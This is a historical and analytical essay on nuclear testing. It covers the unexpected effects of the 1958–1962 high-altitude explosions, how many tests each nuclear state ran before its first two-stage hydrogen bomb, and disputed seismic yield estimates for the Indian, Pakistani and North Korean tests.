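The effects of high-altitude explosions were even harder to predict. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976) quotes Bethe's 1957 warning that definite predictions about such tests would be very difficult. In August 1958 the United States exploded two 3.8-megaton devices, Teak and Orange, at heights of 77 and 43 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Teak cut the island's radio links for many hours, and one of the first messages to get through was "Are you still there?" Honolulu had to suspend air services. The radio blackout in Hawaii began about 20 minutes after the explosion, because the debris had to rise several hundred kilometres before much of its radiation could reach the upper air over Honolulu.

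Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 kilometres above the same island on 9 July 1962, also produced an electromagnetic pulse, a very short and powerful burst of radio waves. The pulse put out street lights on Oahu, some 1,300 kilometres away. Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the damage. Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* mentions hundreds of failed street lights and widespread telephone outages. But the physicist John Malik's chapter on the pulse in Hoerlin's review lists only one telephone problem, the probable failure of a microwave relay on Kauai, and reports no rise in radio or television repairs. Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites a Sandia laboratory report that only 1% of the street lights failed.

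*Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) calls the electromagnetic pulse unexpected, which is compatible with Discover's report that scientists had predicted a much weaker one. Experimenters had known since Trinity that nuclear explosions could burn out nearby electrical equipment. Around 1960 people also worried that an explosion close to buried missiles might push aside the Earth's magnetic field and induce damaging currents in cables. But nobody could explain the very short, strong pulses from the high-altitude tests of 1962 until Conrad Longmire did in 1964.

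Longmire's explanation begins with the gamma rays from the explosion, which travel down almost freely until they reach thicker air about 30 kilometres above the ground. There they knock electrons out of air molecules, mostly in the direction the rays were already travelling. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of all these electrons the same way, so together they act like an enormous radio antenna. The electrons also move at about 94% of the speed of light and nearly keep up with the waves they emit. For an observer straight ahead, waves that an electron emits over a short time $t$ arrive within a time

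$$T = \left(1 - \frac{v}{c}\right)t$$

where $v$ is the electron's speed and $c$ the speed of light. Here $T$ is about a seventeenth of $t$. The energy therefore arrives in a much shorter and stronger burst, which peaks after about ten billionths of a second.

Physicists had known all the processes in this explanation since the 1920s, so a theorist could in principle have predicted the pulse before 1962. No laboratory experiment could have shown it at full strength, because the layer of thin air that emits the pulse is several kilometres deep and hundreds of kilometres across.

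### The artificial radiation belt

In 1958 the physicist James Van Allen discovered belts of fast electrons and protons trapped around the Earth by its magnetic field. A few months earlier, Nicholas Christofilos of Livermore had suggested that a nuclear explosion could create such a belt. Operation Argus confirmed this later in 1958, when three small explosions over the South Atlantic created belts that lasted several weeks.

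Physicists therefore knew that Starfish Prime could add electrons to space. But Time reported that Van Allen and other American scientists had expected little effect on the natural belt and thought any extra radiation would disappear within days. According to Van Allen's later figures, 15% of the trapped electrons remained after five and a half months and 10% after a year. Hoerlin describes the artificial belt's strength and long life as unexpected.

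Earlier tests had given conflicting indications of how strong the Starfish Prime radiation belt would be. Earth's magnetic field traps some of the electrons emitted by decaying fission products, and the share trapped depends on where the debris goes. After Teak, it was about one in ten million. After Starfish Prime, jets of debris rose to heights of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, and the field trapped about 5%. Estimates for Argus range from 2% to 27%, depending partly on the electrons' energy, so Argus was the better guide. Starfish Prime had about 800 times the yield of each Argus explosion, which should have suggested a far stronger belt. The belt's lifetime was harder to infer from Argus, because the Argus belts lay farther out, where magnetic disturbances remove electrons faster.

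The trapped electrons damaged the solar cells that powered satellites. Ariel, a British-American satellite, began to fail four days after the explosion. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August, and Traac failed later that month. Hoerlin counts these three, *Discover* counts at least six, and the American Physical Society counts at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The totals probably differ because some include satellites that were damaged but kept working for a time.

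Predictions made after the test were not reliable either. In UC San Diego's *Carl E. McIlwain comments on nuclear test ban* (1963), the physicist Carl McIlwain explained that nobody had measured the natural belts precisely before 1962, so it was hard to tell what the explosions had added. He expected the effects to last two or three decades, but Hoerlin reported that electrons in the main belt had lifetimes of three months to several years.

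Computers have become much better, but Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010) estimate in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* that predictions of trapped radiation could still be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. Modellers have few explosions to check their calculations against. Gombosi and colleagues list 17 at high altitude, the last on 1 November 1962.

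## How many tests each country needed to build a hydrogen bomb

The designers of the first hydrogen bombs also had few relevant explosions to check their calculations against. The United States had carried out 30 nuclear tests before its first two-stage device worked, and China only four. These two countries, the Soviet Union, Britain and France carried out a total of 101 tests before their first successes, but only about 13 involved fusion.

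### What counts as a hydrogen bomb

These counts depend on the definition of a hydrogen bomb. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device of about 400 kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. It was a fission bomb with fusion fuel built into it, not a two-stage weapon, and designers can't scale up that kind of bomb indefinitely. *Time* and *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) both date the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to this test. The Soviet Union had carried out only three tests before it, compared with 23 before its first test of a two-stage weapon.

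Boosted bombs are also hard to classify, because they depend on fusion but get nearly all of their energy from fission. A boosted bomb is a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel, which releases neutrons that split more of the fissile material.

Official and press descriptions of tests can mislead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) labels Greenhouse George, a May 1951 experiment, the "first thermonuclear test explosion", although George was not a two-stage bomb. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a Manchester Guardian report of 1 June 1957 announcing Britain's "Second H-Test". The device was a very large fission bomb, a fact the British government concealed until the end of the Cold War.

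In 1965, China's nuclear ministry defined a hydrogen bomb as having a yield above 1 megaton, with more than 30% of the energy from fusion (Zhang, 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). China's first two-stage device, tested in December 1966, yielded only 122 kilotons because its designers had deliberately limited the yield. Many Chinese experts count it as their country's first hydrogen bomb, while Western writers usually choose the full-sized test of June 1967.

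The count also depends on whether "working" means a first success or a weapon that an aircraft or missile can deliver. The first successful American device was far too heavy for an aircraft to carry, whereas the Soviet Union, Britain and China each dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft at or soon after their first success.

The table counts the first two-stage test that the device's designers considered a success as each country's first hydrogen bomb, even if the device was not a usable weapon. India and North Korea also claim to have tested hydrogen bombs, but those claims are disputed.

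| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage test | Years between | Earlier tests | Earlier tests involving fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 | 30 | 2 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 | 23 | 2 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5.1 | 15 | 5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2.2 | 4 | 1 |
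| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 | 29 | At least 3 |

The American figure leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the Department of Energy does not count as tests. The last column includes boosted bombs and other single-stage devices with fusion fuel. It is less certain than the column before it because governments have published the dates of their tests more fully than the purposes.

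### From Greenhouse George to Ivy Mike

American physicists began to think about a hydrogen bomb in 1942. For years Edward Teller promoted a design later called the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a mass of deuterium. Mark Chadwick recounts in *The spark of the Super* (2026) that calculations, first by human computers and then by machines, kept showing that the design would fail because the fuel would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Los Alamos therefore rejected it without a nuclear test.

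President Truman made the hydrogen bomb a priority in early 1950, after the first Soviet fission test. A year later the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a bomb with two stages, and Teller found a better way for the first stage to act on the second. They described the idea in a report of 9 March 1951. The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first device based on it, later said Teller had thought of "something everyone should have known". The idea came from reasoning about known physics, not from a test result.

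Greenhouse George exploded two months after Teller and Ulam's report, so its results did not lead to their breakthrough. Los Alamos had planned the test before then, to see whether a large fission explosion could ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. Physicists were finishing the calculations for George when Teller and Ulam had their idea. The test yielded 225 kilotons and, according to Chadwick, produced the first sustained burning of deuterium and tritium. The Item test, about two weeks later, was the first of a boosted bomb.

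The next test of a thermonuclear design, Ivy Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons on 1 November 1952. Chadwick notes that its designers, unlike those of fission weapons, had few intermediate tests to confirm their progress. Their fallback was King, a 500-kiloton fission bomb that Los Alamos exploded two weeks after Mike. It would have given the United States a very powerful weapon even if Mike had failed.

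Most of the 30 tests before Mike had other purposes. Six of them, including the two at Bikini in 1946, were meant to measure the effects of explosions, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Many others improved fission bombs. These were relevant to the hydrogen bomb because a two-stage weapon needs a dependable fission primary, but Los Alamos would have carried out most of them anyway.

The first American success was not yet a weapon. Castle Bravo later used solid fuel, but the United States did not drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft until the Cherokee test in May 1956, and that bomb missed its target by about six kilometres. Depending on which test counts as the first hydrogen bomb, the number of earlier American tests is 13 (before George), 30 (before Mike), 43 (before Bravo) or 69 (before Cherokee).

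### The Soviet tests of 1953 and 1955

The Soviet Union had exploded only three fission bombs, one in 1949 and two in 1951, before it tested its device with built-in fusion fuel in August 1953. The device was the first to use lithium deuteride, the solid fuel that the United States adopted for Bravo. It was also small enough to become a usable bomb.

This success may have delayed the two-stage bomb, because Soviet designers at first tried to make the same design more powerful. In the spring of 1954, Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues had an idea similar to Teller and Ulam's. They tested another single-stage bomb with fusion fuel on 6 November 1955 and a two-stage bomb on 22 November. The two-stage bomb yielded about 1.6 megatons and is the 24th Soviet test on Russia's official list.

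An aircraft dropped that bomb six months before Cherokee. The United States was therefore three years ahead in exploding a two-stage device but half a year behind in dropping one from an aircraft.

### Britain's disappointing shots of 1957

Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Its designers, at Aldermaston, knew the wartime work at Los Alamos but not Teller and Ulam's design. They soon considered a staged weapon. At first they thought it might need three stages, but by April 1956 they had settled on two.

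The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, said in a public broadcast, "You cannot prove a bomb until it has exploded." Britain exploded nine devices before it tested a two-stage bomb: one in 1952, two in 1953 and six in 1956. Two of the 1956 devices, tested in Operation Mosaic, contained some fusion fuel.

Britain's first two-stage bomb exploded over the Pacific on 15 May 1957, in the Grapple series, with a yield of about 300 kilotons, far below the intended megaton. The second Grapple shot, on 31 May, was a large fission bomb that the press took for a hydrogen bomb. It yielded 720 to 800 kilotons. Its designers had hoped that fusion fuel would increase the yield, but the theorist Henry Hulme doubted that the fuel had contributed at all. The third shot, in June, was a modified version of the first and had an even lower yield. William Cook, who ran the hydrogen bomb work, told the task force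 commander that they hadn't "got it right".

Billaud and Journé date Britain's hydrogen bomb from the first shot, which had two stages and produced some fusion, although its designers thought it had failed. That dating reduces the number of earlier tests from 15 to nine.

The designers went back to their calculations and changed the bomb. They were in a hurry because an international halt to testing seemed likely. They had only one fast computer, an IBM 704, and it could not finish the calculations for two candidate designs in time, so they tested the simpler one. After three more fission tests in Australia, that design, Grapple X, exploded off Christmas Island on 8 November 1957.

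Grapple X yielded 1.8 megatons instead of the 1 megaton its designers had predicted. The explosion damaged buildings, fuel tanks and helicopters on the island, where about 3,000 men were based. As at Trinity and Bravo, the yield was well above the best estimate but within the limit that planners had used for safety, in this case 2 megatons. For the next test, in April 1958, the theorist Keith Roberts calculated that the yield could reach 3 megatons, and it did.

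### China's short path

China began work on the hydrogen bomb well before it had a fission bomb. In December 1960 its nuclear ministry set up a separate group of theorists, and the physicist Yu Min joined a month later. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample fission bomb but refused in 1959 to deliver it.

In 1964 and 1965 the theorists searched foreign publications for clues. They borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library and, according to Zhang, found only one sentence, which mentioned a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's. They also studied two designs in detail. One resembled the Classical Super, and their simulations, like the American ones, showed that it would lose too much energy. The other resembled the Soviet device of 1953, and they calculated that it could not give them the light megaton weapon they wanted.

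In late September 1965 Yu and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use the computers there. The machines were so unreliable that physicists checked the calculations by hand. One day a programmer calculated a yield of 3 megatons, and the group celebrated until someone found that she had entered the wrong number for the fuel. The mistake gave them a clue about what a successful design would need. On 29 October, during an evening walk, Yu explained to a colleague how a two-stage bomb might work. They ran the first calculations three days later and got the results he had expected.

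China then planned three tests. The first, on 9 May 1966, was a single-stage bomb with fusion fuel. The designers had taken data on this fuel from foreign publications and wanted to check calculations based on those data against an actual explosion. It yielded 220 kilotons. The second, China's fifth nuclear test overall, was the two-stage device of 28 December 1966. Its designers aimed for about 100 kilotons, to limit fallout, and got 122. On 17 June 1967 an aircraft dropped the full-sized version, which yielded 3.3 megatons, slightly above the designers' range of 1.5 to 3.

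Besides these few nuclear tests, the designers carried out hundreds of trials with conventional explosives between January and April 1966 to develop the primary, which they based on the fission bomb they had tested in 1964. Much as Los Alamos had prepared King, they also prepared a large single-stage bomb in case the December test failed, but they never had to test it.

### France's long path

France took eight and a half years, longer than any of the other countries, although Billaud and Journé point out that its scientists started with great advantages over the Americans of 1948. By the 1960s the French knew that hydrogen bombs worked, which fuel they used, and roughly how heavy and powerful American ones were. They also had powerful American computers.

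The French government did not make the hydrogen bomb a priority until January 1966, when President de Gaulle, who feared that China would get ahead of France, demanded a first explosion by 1968. The armed forces had worried about the bomb's cost and asked for fission weapons.

French designers then spent more than a year on an inefficient approach. Two tests in the autumn of 1966, Rigel and Sirius, produced disappointing amounts of fusion, and so did Antarès in June 1967. But Rigel and Sirius confirmed that the simulation codes and physical data were sound. The solution first appeared in simulation results, where the scientist Joseph Crozier noticed an effect he could not explain. Colleagues worked out what it was, and in April 1967 Michel Carayol used it to design a two-stage bomb. Carayol described his idea in a very short note, but hardly anyone took it up.

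That September the British physicist William Cook, who had led Britain's hydrogen bomb work, passed the French some brief information through a military attaché in London, which confirmed that Carayol was right. France dropped the other designs and tested Carayol's on 24 August 1968 in the Canopus explosion, which yielded 2.6 megatons, according to The National Interest's *The Story of How France Built Nuclear Weapons*. A second device worked two weeks later, and the designers never fired a third, which they had built in case the British had misled them.

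Billaud, who directed the French design centre until 1966, estimates that the tip saved only a month or two. He also suspects that without it France would first have tested one or two smaller two-stage devices, so the tip may have reduced the number of tests. His account is valuable because he was there, but he lost his post during the crisis and disputes other people's claims to credit, so he had reasons to play down help from abroad and to blame the delay on the government. Still, the government did neglect the work, and he also reports that he failed to see the value of Carayol's design.

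France had carried out 29 tests before Canopus, 17 in the Sahara and 12 in Polynesia, including one safety trial. Most were for the fission warheads that the armed forces had ordered.

### Why the numbers differ

Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible must have helped every country after the United States, because it gave designers a reason to keep looking when their first ideas failed. But it can't explain the differences among the four later countries, since all of them knew. France already knew when it began testing and still took the longest.

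Espionage explains less than is often assumed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, knew the early American ideas. Britain arrested him in early 1950, a year before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough, so he could not have passed it on. In 1959, after his release, he met Qian Sanqiang, one of the leaders of China's programme. Zhang thinks the meeting may have influenced the Chinese design that resembled the Classical Super, but that design was a dead end. The best documented leak of useful information was Cook's tip to France, which arrived after the French had found the answer themselves.

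Analysing fallout from other countries' tests probably helped Britain. From the debris of the Soviet test of November 1955, British scientists worked out that the bomb had two stages, and within five months they had changed their own design from three stages to two. France did not collect such debris, which Billaud regretted, especially after China began testing in 1964. But the method had limits, since Aldermaston's first two-stage bomb still fell far short.

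More computing power did not mean fewer tests. France used an IBM Stretch, one of the most powerful computers of its time, but needed more tests than China, whose machines were so unstable that people had to check their output by hand. Calculation was still very important. American and Chinese physicists used it to reject versions of the Classical Super without a test, and in both China and France, unexpected computer results helped lead to a working design.

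Scarce material and short deadlines limited the number of tests. China had no plutonium or tritium for its early devices, and Britain had little time because it expected a test ban. The United States had plenty of material and many kinds of fission weapon to develop, so it tested often while its designers worked on the hydrogen bomb.

The most important difference was how long each country took to find the central idea of a two-stage bomb. The next table divides each country's earlier tests into those before and after it found the idea. The dates are approximate, especially for Britain, where the idea developed gradually.

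| Country | Central idea | Tests before the idea | Tests between idea and success | Months from idea to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 1951 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | Spring 1954 | 8 | 15 | About 20 |
| Britain | By April 1956 | 3 | 12 | About 19 |
| China | October 1965 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| France | April 1967 | 23 | 6 | 17 |

All five countries took between 14 and 20 months to go from the idea to a working hydrogen bomb. In that time the United States carried out 19 other tests and China only two. China was still faster, which suggests that most of the American tests were not necessary for building a hydrogen bomb.

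The interval from first fission test to first hydrogen bomb is misleading for a similar reason. China's was by far the shortest, partly because its theorists had started work nearly four years before its first fission test. They took six years from the founding of their group to the December 1966 test. France and the United States each took less than three years, counting from de Gaulle's demand and Truman's order.

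### Tests used and tests needed

The number of tests a country conducted before it succeeded is an upper limit on the number it needed, since it might have succeeded with fewer. China's count of four is the lowest, but a country working entirely alone might need more. Chinese designers knew from other countries' tests that a hydrogen bomb would work, and they used published foreign data.

The historical record does not establish the minimum number of tests needed. All five countries exploded at least one device containing fusion fuel before their first successful hydrogen bomb, so nobody has shown whether a country could succeed without such a test. They also had little reason to find out, because a test was usually quicker and more convincing than further calculation.

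In the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France, the first device built on the central idea worked. Britain's first device failed, and so did a modified version a month later, even though its designers had the right general idea and had already tested fusion fuel. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, Koon, also failed, about 17 months after Mike had succeeded. Designers who understood the principle therefore had a good chance of succeeding on the first attempt, but they could still make mistakes in a particular design.

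Even designers who built a working bomb needed the test to find out its yield, because they could not calculate it accurately. Grapple X exceeded its predicted yield by 80%, and the two Chinese devices exceeded theirs by smaller amounts.

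## Disputed yields in India, Pakistan and North Korea

In May 1998 India announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of about 43 kilotons. Eleven years later K. Santhanam, who had led the defence ministry's team at the test, wrote that the bomb's second stage had failed. Pakistan's tests in late May 1998 and North Korea's between 2006 and 2017 also left doubts about how large the explosions were or what kind of device had produced them. All these tests were underground, so foreign scientists had no fireball to photograph and had to rely mainly on the shaking of the ground.

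### Estimating a yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends out pressure waves that seismometers can record thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists correct the strength of the waves for distance and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude, $m$. They relate it to the yield $Y$, in kilotons, by

$$m = a + b\log_{10}Y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Y = 10^{(m-a)/b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the magnitude that a one-kiloton explosion would have at that site, and $b$ describes how fast the magnitude rises with yield. If $b$ is 0.75, a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude. Frontline's *Spectral defence* explains that $a$ varies considerably from site to site, while $b$ varies much less.

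Both constants depend on the rock and the depth. Hard, wet rock transmits more of an explosion's energy as seismic waves than dry, porous rock or sand, where collapsing pores absorb energy. Greater depth weakens the signal because the weight of the rock above keeps the explosion from pushing the ground outwards as far. Engineers usually bury large explosions deeper than small ones, so depth affects $b$ as well as $a$. The waves also weaken on the way to distant stations, and they weaken more if the rock deep under the site is hot.

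When the Soviet Union tested under a treaty limit of 150 kilotons, some American seismologists applied constants from Nevada and calculated yields of 300 to 500 kilotons. *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues, 1998) recounts that joint experiments later showed the true yields were near 150 kilotons. The Nevada constants were wrong for the Soviet site because it transmitted seismic waves better.

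Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. With $b = 0.75$, an uncertainty of 0.3 in magnitude changes the yield by a factor of

$$10^{0.3/0.75} = 10^{0.4} \approx 2.5.$$

With a best estimate of 20 kilotons, the true yield could then be anywhere from 8 to 50. An error of 0.3 in $a$ has the same effect, and averaging more stations does not reduce it. In the Norwegian defence study *De kjernefysiske prøvesprengningene i India og Pakistan (1974 og 1998)*, Toft (2003) considers a magnitude reliable to about 0.1, so most of the uncertainty usually comes from the constants. The best way to reduce it is to calibrate them against an earlier explosion of known yield at the same site.

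### India's tests of May 1998

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three devices simultaneously at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The government's Press Information Bureau announced that day that the measured yields were "in line with expected values". Six days later a joint statement by the Department of Atomic Energy and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DAE and DRDO 1998) gave yields of about 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device, about 12 for a fission device and less than one for the third. It added that the designers had limited the thermonuclear yield to protect nearby villages. India had not published the expected values beforehand, so outsiders could not check whether the devices had met them.

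Foreign seismologists thought the explosions were much smaller than India claimed. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories put the combined yield at 15 to 25 kilotons, according to Physics Today (1998), although a London verification group considered the readings fairly consistent with India's claims. Terry Wallace of the University of Arizona later calculated a combined yield of 10 to 15 kilotons for all three devices. If the fission device yielded 12 kilotons, his estimate would leave at most about 3 for the hydrogen bomb.

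Sikka and colleagues, who worked at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the laboratory that had designed the devices, defended a total yield of 58 kilotons with two arguments. First, they argued that the average seismic magnitude was too low. The two large explosions were about a kilometre apart on an east–west line, so their waves reached stations to the north together but reached stations to the east or west up to a fifth of a second apart and partly cancelled there. Correcting for this raised the average magnitude from about 5.2 to 5.4. Second, they argued that Wallace had used constants suited to the rock at other sites, whereas India could calibrate against its own 1974 fission test at Pokhran, which had an official yield of 12 to 13 kilotons.

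The table applies the formula to both magnitudes. The last row repeats the Indian calibration with a lower yield for the 1974 test.

| Constants | Total yield at magnitude 5.2 (kilotons) | Total yield at magnitude 5.4 (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace's ($a$ = 4.45, $b$ = 0.75) | 10 | 18 |
| Calibrated on 1974, at 13 kilotons ($a$ = 4.05, $b$ = 0.77) | 31 | 57 |
| Calibrated on 1974, at 8 kilotons ($a$ = 4.20, $b$ = 0.77) | 20 | 36 |

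The choice of constants changes the estimated yield by a factor of three, while the interference correction changes it by less than a factor of two. Much of the disagreement about the 1998 yield therefore comes from disagreement about the 1974 yield. Sublette (2001), in *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?*, reports that two former chairmen of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Homi Sethna and P. K. Iyengar, said the 1974 yield was below the official figure. Iyengar, who had been second in command of the 1974 project, put it at 8 to 10 kilotons. Sublette also compared the crater with those of American excavation tests and concluded that the yield was close to 8 kilotons. Toft disagrees because recordings from a Norwegian seismometer array suggest about 12 kilotons.

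A British group avoided some of these problems by using only the twelve stations that had recorded both tests, since the waves had followed nearly the same paths each time. *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998* (Douglas, 2001) gives a maximum of about 40 kilotons for 1998 if the 1974 test yielded 13, and about 25 if it yielded 8. Surface waves, which travel along the ground instead of through the Earth's interior, gave 15 to 20. The group rejected the interference correction and judged the total to be closer to 20 kilotons than 60.

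It may have rejected the correction too quickly. Sublette sorted the same twelve stations by direction and found that the difference between the 1974 and 1998 signals averaged 0.55 units at the four stations closest to the north–south line and about 0.33 at the other eight. Interference would produce roughly this pattern, though four stations are few and their readings scatter widely. Using only those four and a 1974 yield of 8 kilotons, he calculated a total of about 43 kilotons, which leaves 31 for the thermonuclear device. With the official 1974 yield, the same four stations would give a total of about 70 kilotons, more than India has ever claimed.

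### The evidence from the rock

India also had evidence that foreign seismologists lacked. Within weeks of the explosion, engineers drilled into the rock around the thermonuclear device and brought up radioactive samples. *Post shot radioactivity measurements on samples extracted from thermonuclear test site* (Manohar, Tomar and colleagues, 1999) reports a yield of 50 ± 10 kilotons, calculated from these samples.

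Radiochemistry is reputed to be the most accurate way to measure a yield, but the Bhabha chemists used a weaker version of it. At Trinity, chemists compared fission products with unsplit plutonium in the same sample, so they did not need to find all the debris. Publishing such a ratio would reveal something about the bomb's design. The Bhabha chemists instead published an estimate of the total number of fissions, based on how radioactivity varied with depth and on the assumption that it spread evenly to the edge of the cavity. They took the cavity's radius to be 40 metres, with an error of 4, but their drilling had confirmed only that it was more than 32 metres. The calculated yield grows with the square of the radius, so a radius of 32 metres would give 32 kilotons, as Sublette points out.

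The samples also contained manganese-54 and other isotopes that the fast neutrons from fusion produce in rock. India's scientists cited these as proof that the hydrogen bomb had worked. But its first stage was a boosted fission bomb, which also produces fusion neutrons, so some of these isotopes should have appeared even if the second stage had failed completely. Only the amount could show whether the second stage had worked, and calculating the expected amount requires knowing how many neutrons escaped from the device and exactly what the surrounding rock contained.

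### Santhanam's challenge in 2009

Santhanam's organisation had built the conventional explosives for the thermonuclear device and installed many of the instruments around the shafts. In August 2009 he said publicly that the yield had been much lower than India claimed. The next month, in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam 2009), he and the former government adviser Ashok Parthasarathi wrote that the second stage had failed.

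According to the article, the defence scientists had reported low seismic readings as early as 1998. The national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, called a meeting late that year at which the two laboratories argued at length and neither gave way. Mishra then took a voice vote that included the heads of the armed forces, and announced that the government would stand by the view of R. Chidambaram, who had headed the Atomic Energy Commission during the tests. *'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted* (Varadarajan, 2009) gives a different account from a former official, who said the Bhabha scientists showed at the meeting that the defence organisation's instruments had been faulty.

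Santhanam's physical evidence came mostly from the surface of the test site. He wrote that the fission bomb had left a crater 25 metres across, and that a successful 50-kiloton thermonuclear explosion should have left one almost 70 metres across. Instead, the thermonuclear test left no crater, and the winch frame over the shaft was still standing. According to The Hindu, Chidambaram replied that the two devices had exploded in different rocks, the thermonuclear one in granite, and that he could not understand what scaling law Santhanam had used.

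Chidambaram was right on this point. Doubling the yield in the same rock widens an underground cavity by only about a quarter, so 25 metres would become about 31. Whether the cavity collapses into a crater depends heavily on depth. Sublette, who thought India's figure too high, still found that a 43-kiloton explosion about 250 metres down could have left no surface crater. He also put the fission bomb's crater at roughly 80 metres across, more than three times Santhanam's figure.

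The two laboratories also disagreed about the yield of the fission bomb, though both considered it a success. Santhanam put it at 25 kilotons and said that the Bhabha scientists had accepted this, but Chidambaram said their figure was 15. The joint statement of 1998 gave about 12. Santhanam's figure for this one bomb is at least as large as the British group's estimate for the whole day, so either his instruments read too high or the British estimate was too low.

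Other parts of his case are harder to dismiss. He wrote that after eleven years India had not turned the thermonuclear device into a usable weapon, although it had deployed the fission bomb. Iyengar supported him, saying there was strong reason to believe that the thermonuclear fuel "had not fully burnt", according to domain-b's *Pokhran row* (2009). Anil Kakodkar, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the tests had been fully successful and that India could build weapons of up to 200 kilotons.

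The second stage probably released some energy but less than its designers intended. Most independent estimates are too low for a complete success, and the official figure depends on a 1974 yield that senior Indian scientists have disputed. The evidence for a complete failure is no stronger than that for a complete success. A failure would not have been unusual. Arms Control Wonk (2009) notes that China's seventh nuclear test, of a thermonuclear device, fizzled with an estimated yield of 15 to 25 kilotons, even though China had successfully tested a full-sized one in June 1967.

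### Pakistan's tests and the problem of counting

On 28 May 1998, Pakistan responded to India's tests with what it described as five simultaneous explosions, followed by a sixth on 30 May. Pakistan released few technical details. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998), Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known figure in the country's nuclear programme, said that the first five explosions were of a fission bomb of 30 to 35 kilotons and four small weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* compares the announced yields with Wallace's estimates.

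| Date | Announced yield (kilotons) | Wallace's estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 40–45 | 9–12 |
| 30 May | 15–18 | 4–6 |

These estimates are uncertain because Pakistan had no earlier test to calibrate against, but the constants would have to be far off to remove a gap of about four times. UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests* notes that aftershocks of a magnitude 6.9 earthquake in Afghanistan obscured the second explosion, which made it harder to measure. In Pakistan, unlike in India, no senior scientist has publicly challenged the official account.

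Seismologists also doubted the number of explosions. Several devices that go off together produce a single seismic signal, which does not show whether five bombs exploded or one. Toft thinks Pakistan probably exaggerated its count. Pakistan's official total of six matched India's, which consisted of one explosion in 1974 and five in 1998.

India announced that its last two tests, of small devices on 13 May 1998, had yields of 0.2 to 0.6 kilotons, but no foreign station recorded anything. The nearest station in the international monitoring network, at Nilore in Pakistan, was only 740 kilometres away. One team of seismologists calculated that it should have detected an explosion of more than about 30 tons, or more than 300 tons if the devices lay in loose sand. Chidambaram argued that the ground at Pokhran weakened the signals. India published a photograph of a small crater and radiation measurements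 from the sites, so some kind of nuclear explosion probably took place, but its yield remains unknown.

Low-yield explosions are again in dispute. In September 2026 the American government was holding confidential talks with China about suspected secret tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth, 2026) treats the accusation as unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. If outsiders cannot be sure that a small test happened, they cannot judge from seismic waves whether it met its designers' predictions.

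### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

North Korea's first test is a rare case in which outsiders knew the forecast. Shortly before the explosion on 9 October 2006, North Korea told China to expect about 4 kilotons. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) lists the magnitude measured by the international monitoring network as 4.08. Wallace's constants for Pokhran would give a yield of 0.3 kilotons, and the Indian constants 1.1. Neither set describes North Korean rock, but even the Indian constants, which had supported India's high claims, give only about a quarter of the forecast. The United States, France and South Korea all put the explosion below 1 kiloton, while Russia alone announced 5 to 15 kilotons.

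North Korea's 2006 device almost certainly fizzled. North Korea could have been testing a deliberately small design, but then it would have had little reason to tell China to expect 4 kilotons. Seismic waves do not reveal why the device failed, and North Korea has published nothing about the cause.

North Korea carried out larger tests in 2009 and 2013 and two more in 2016. It called the January 2016 device a hydrogen bomb, but *North Korea's Sixth Nuclear Test*, published by the National Committee on North Korea, an American organisation, says the yield was too low for a successful two-stage weapon. Some experts suggested that the device was a boosted fission bomb. *The Latest North Korean Nuclear Test*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, estimates that the September 2016 test yielded 15 to 25 kilotons.

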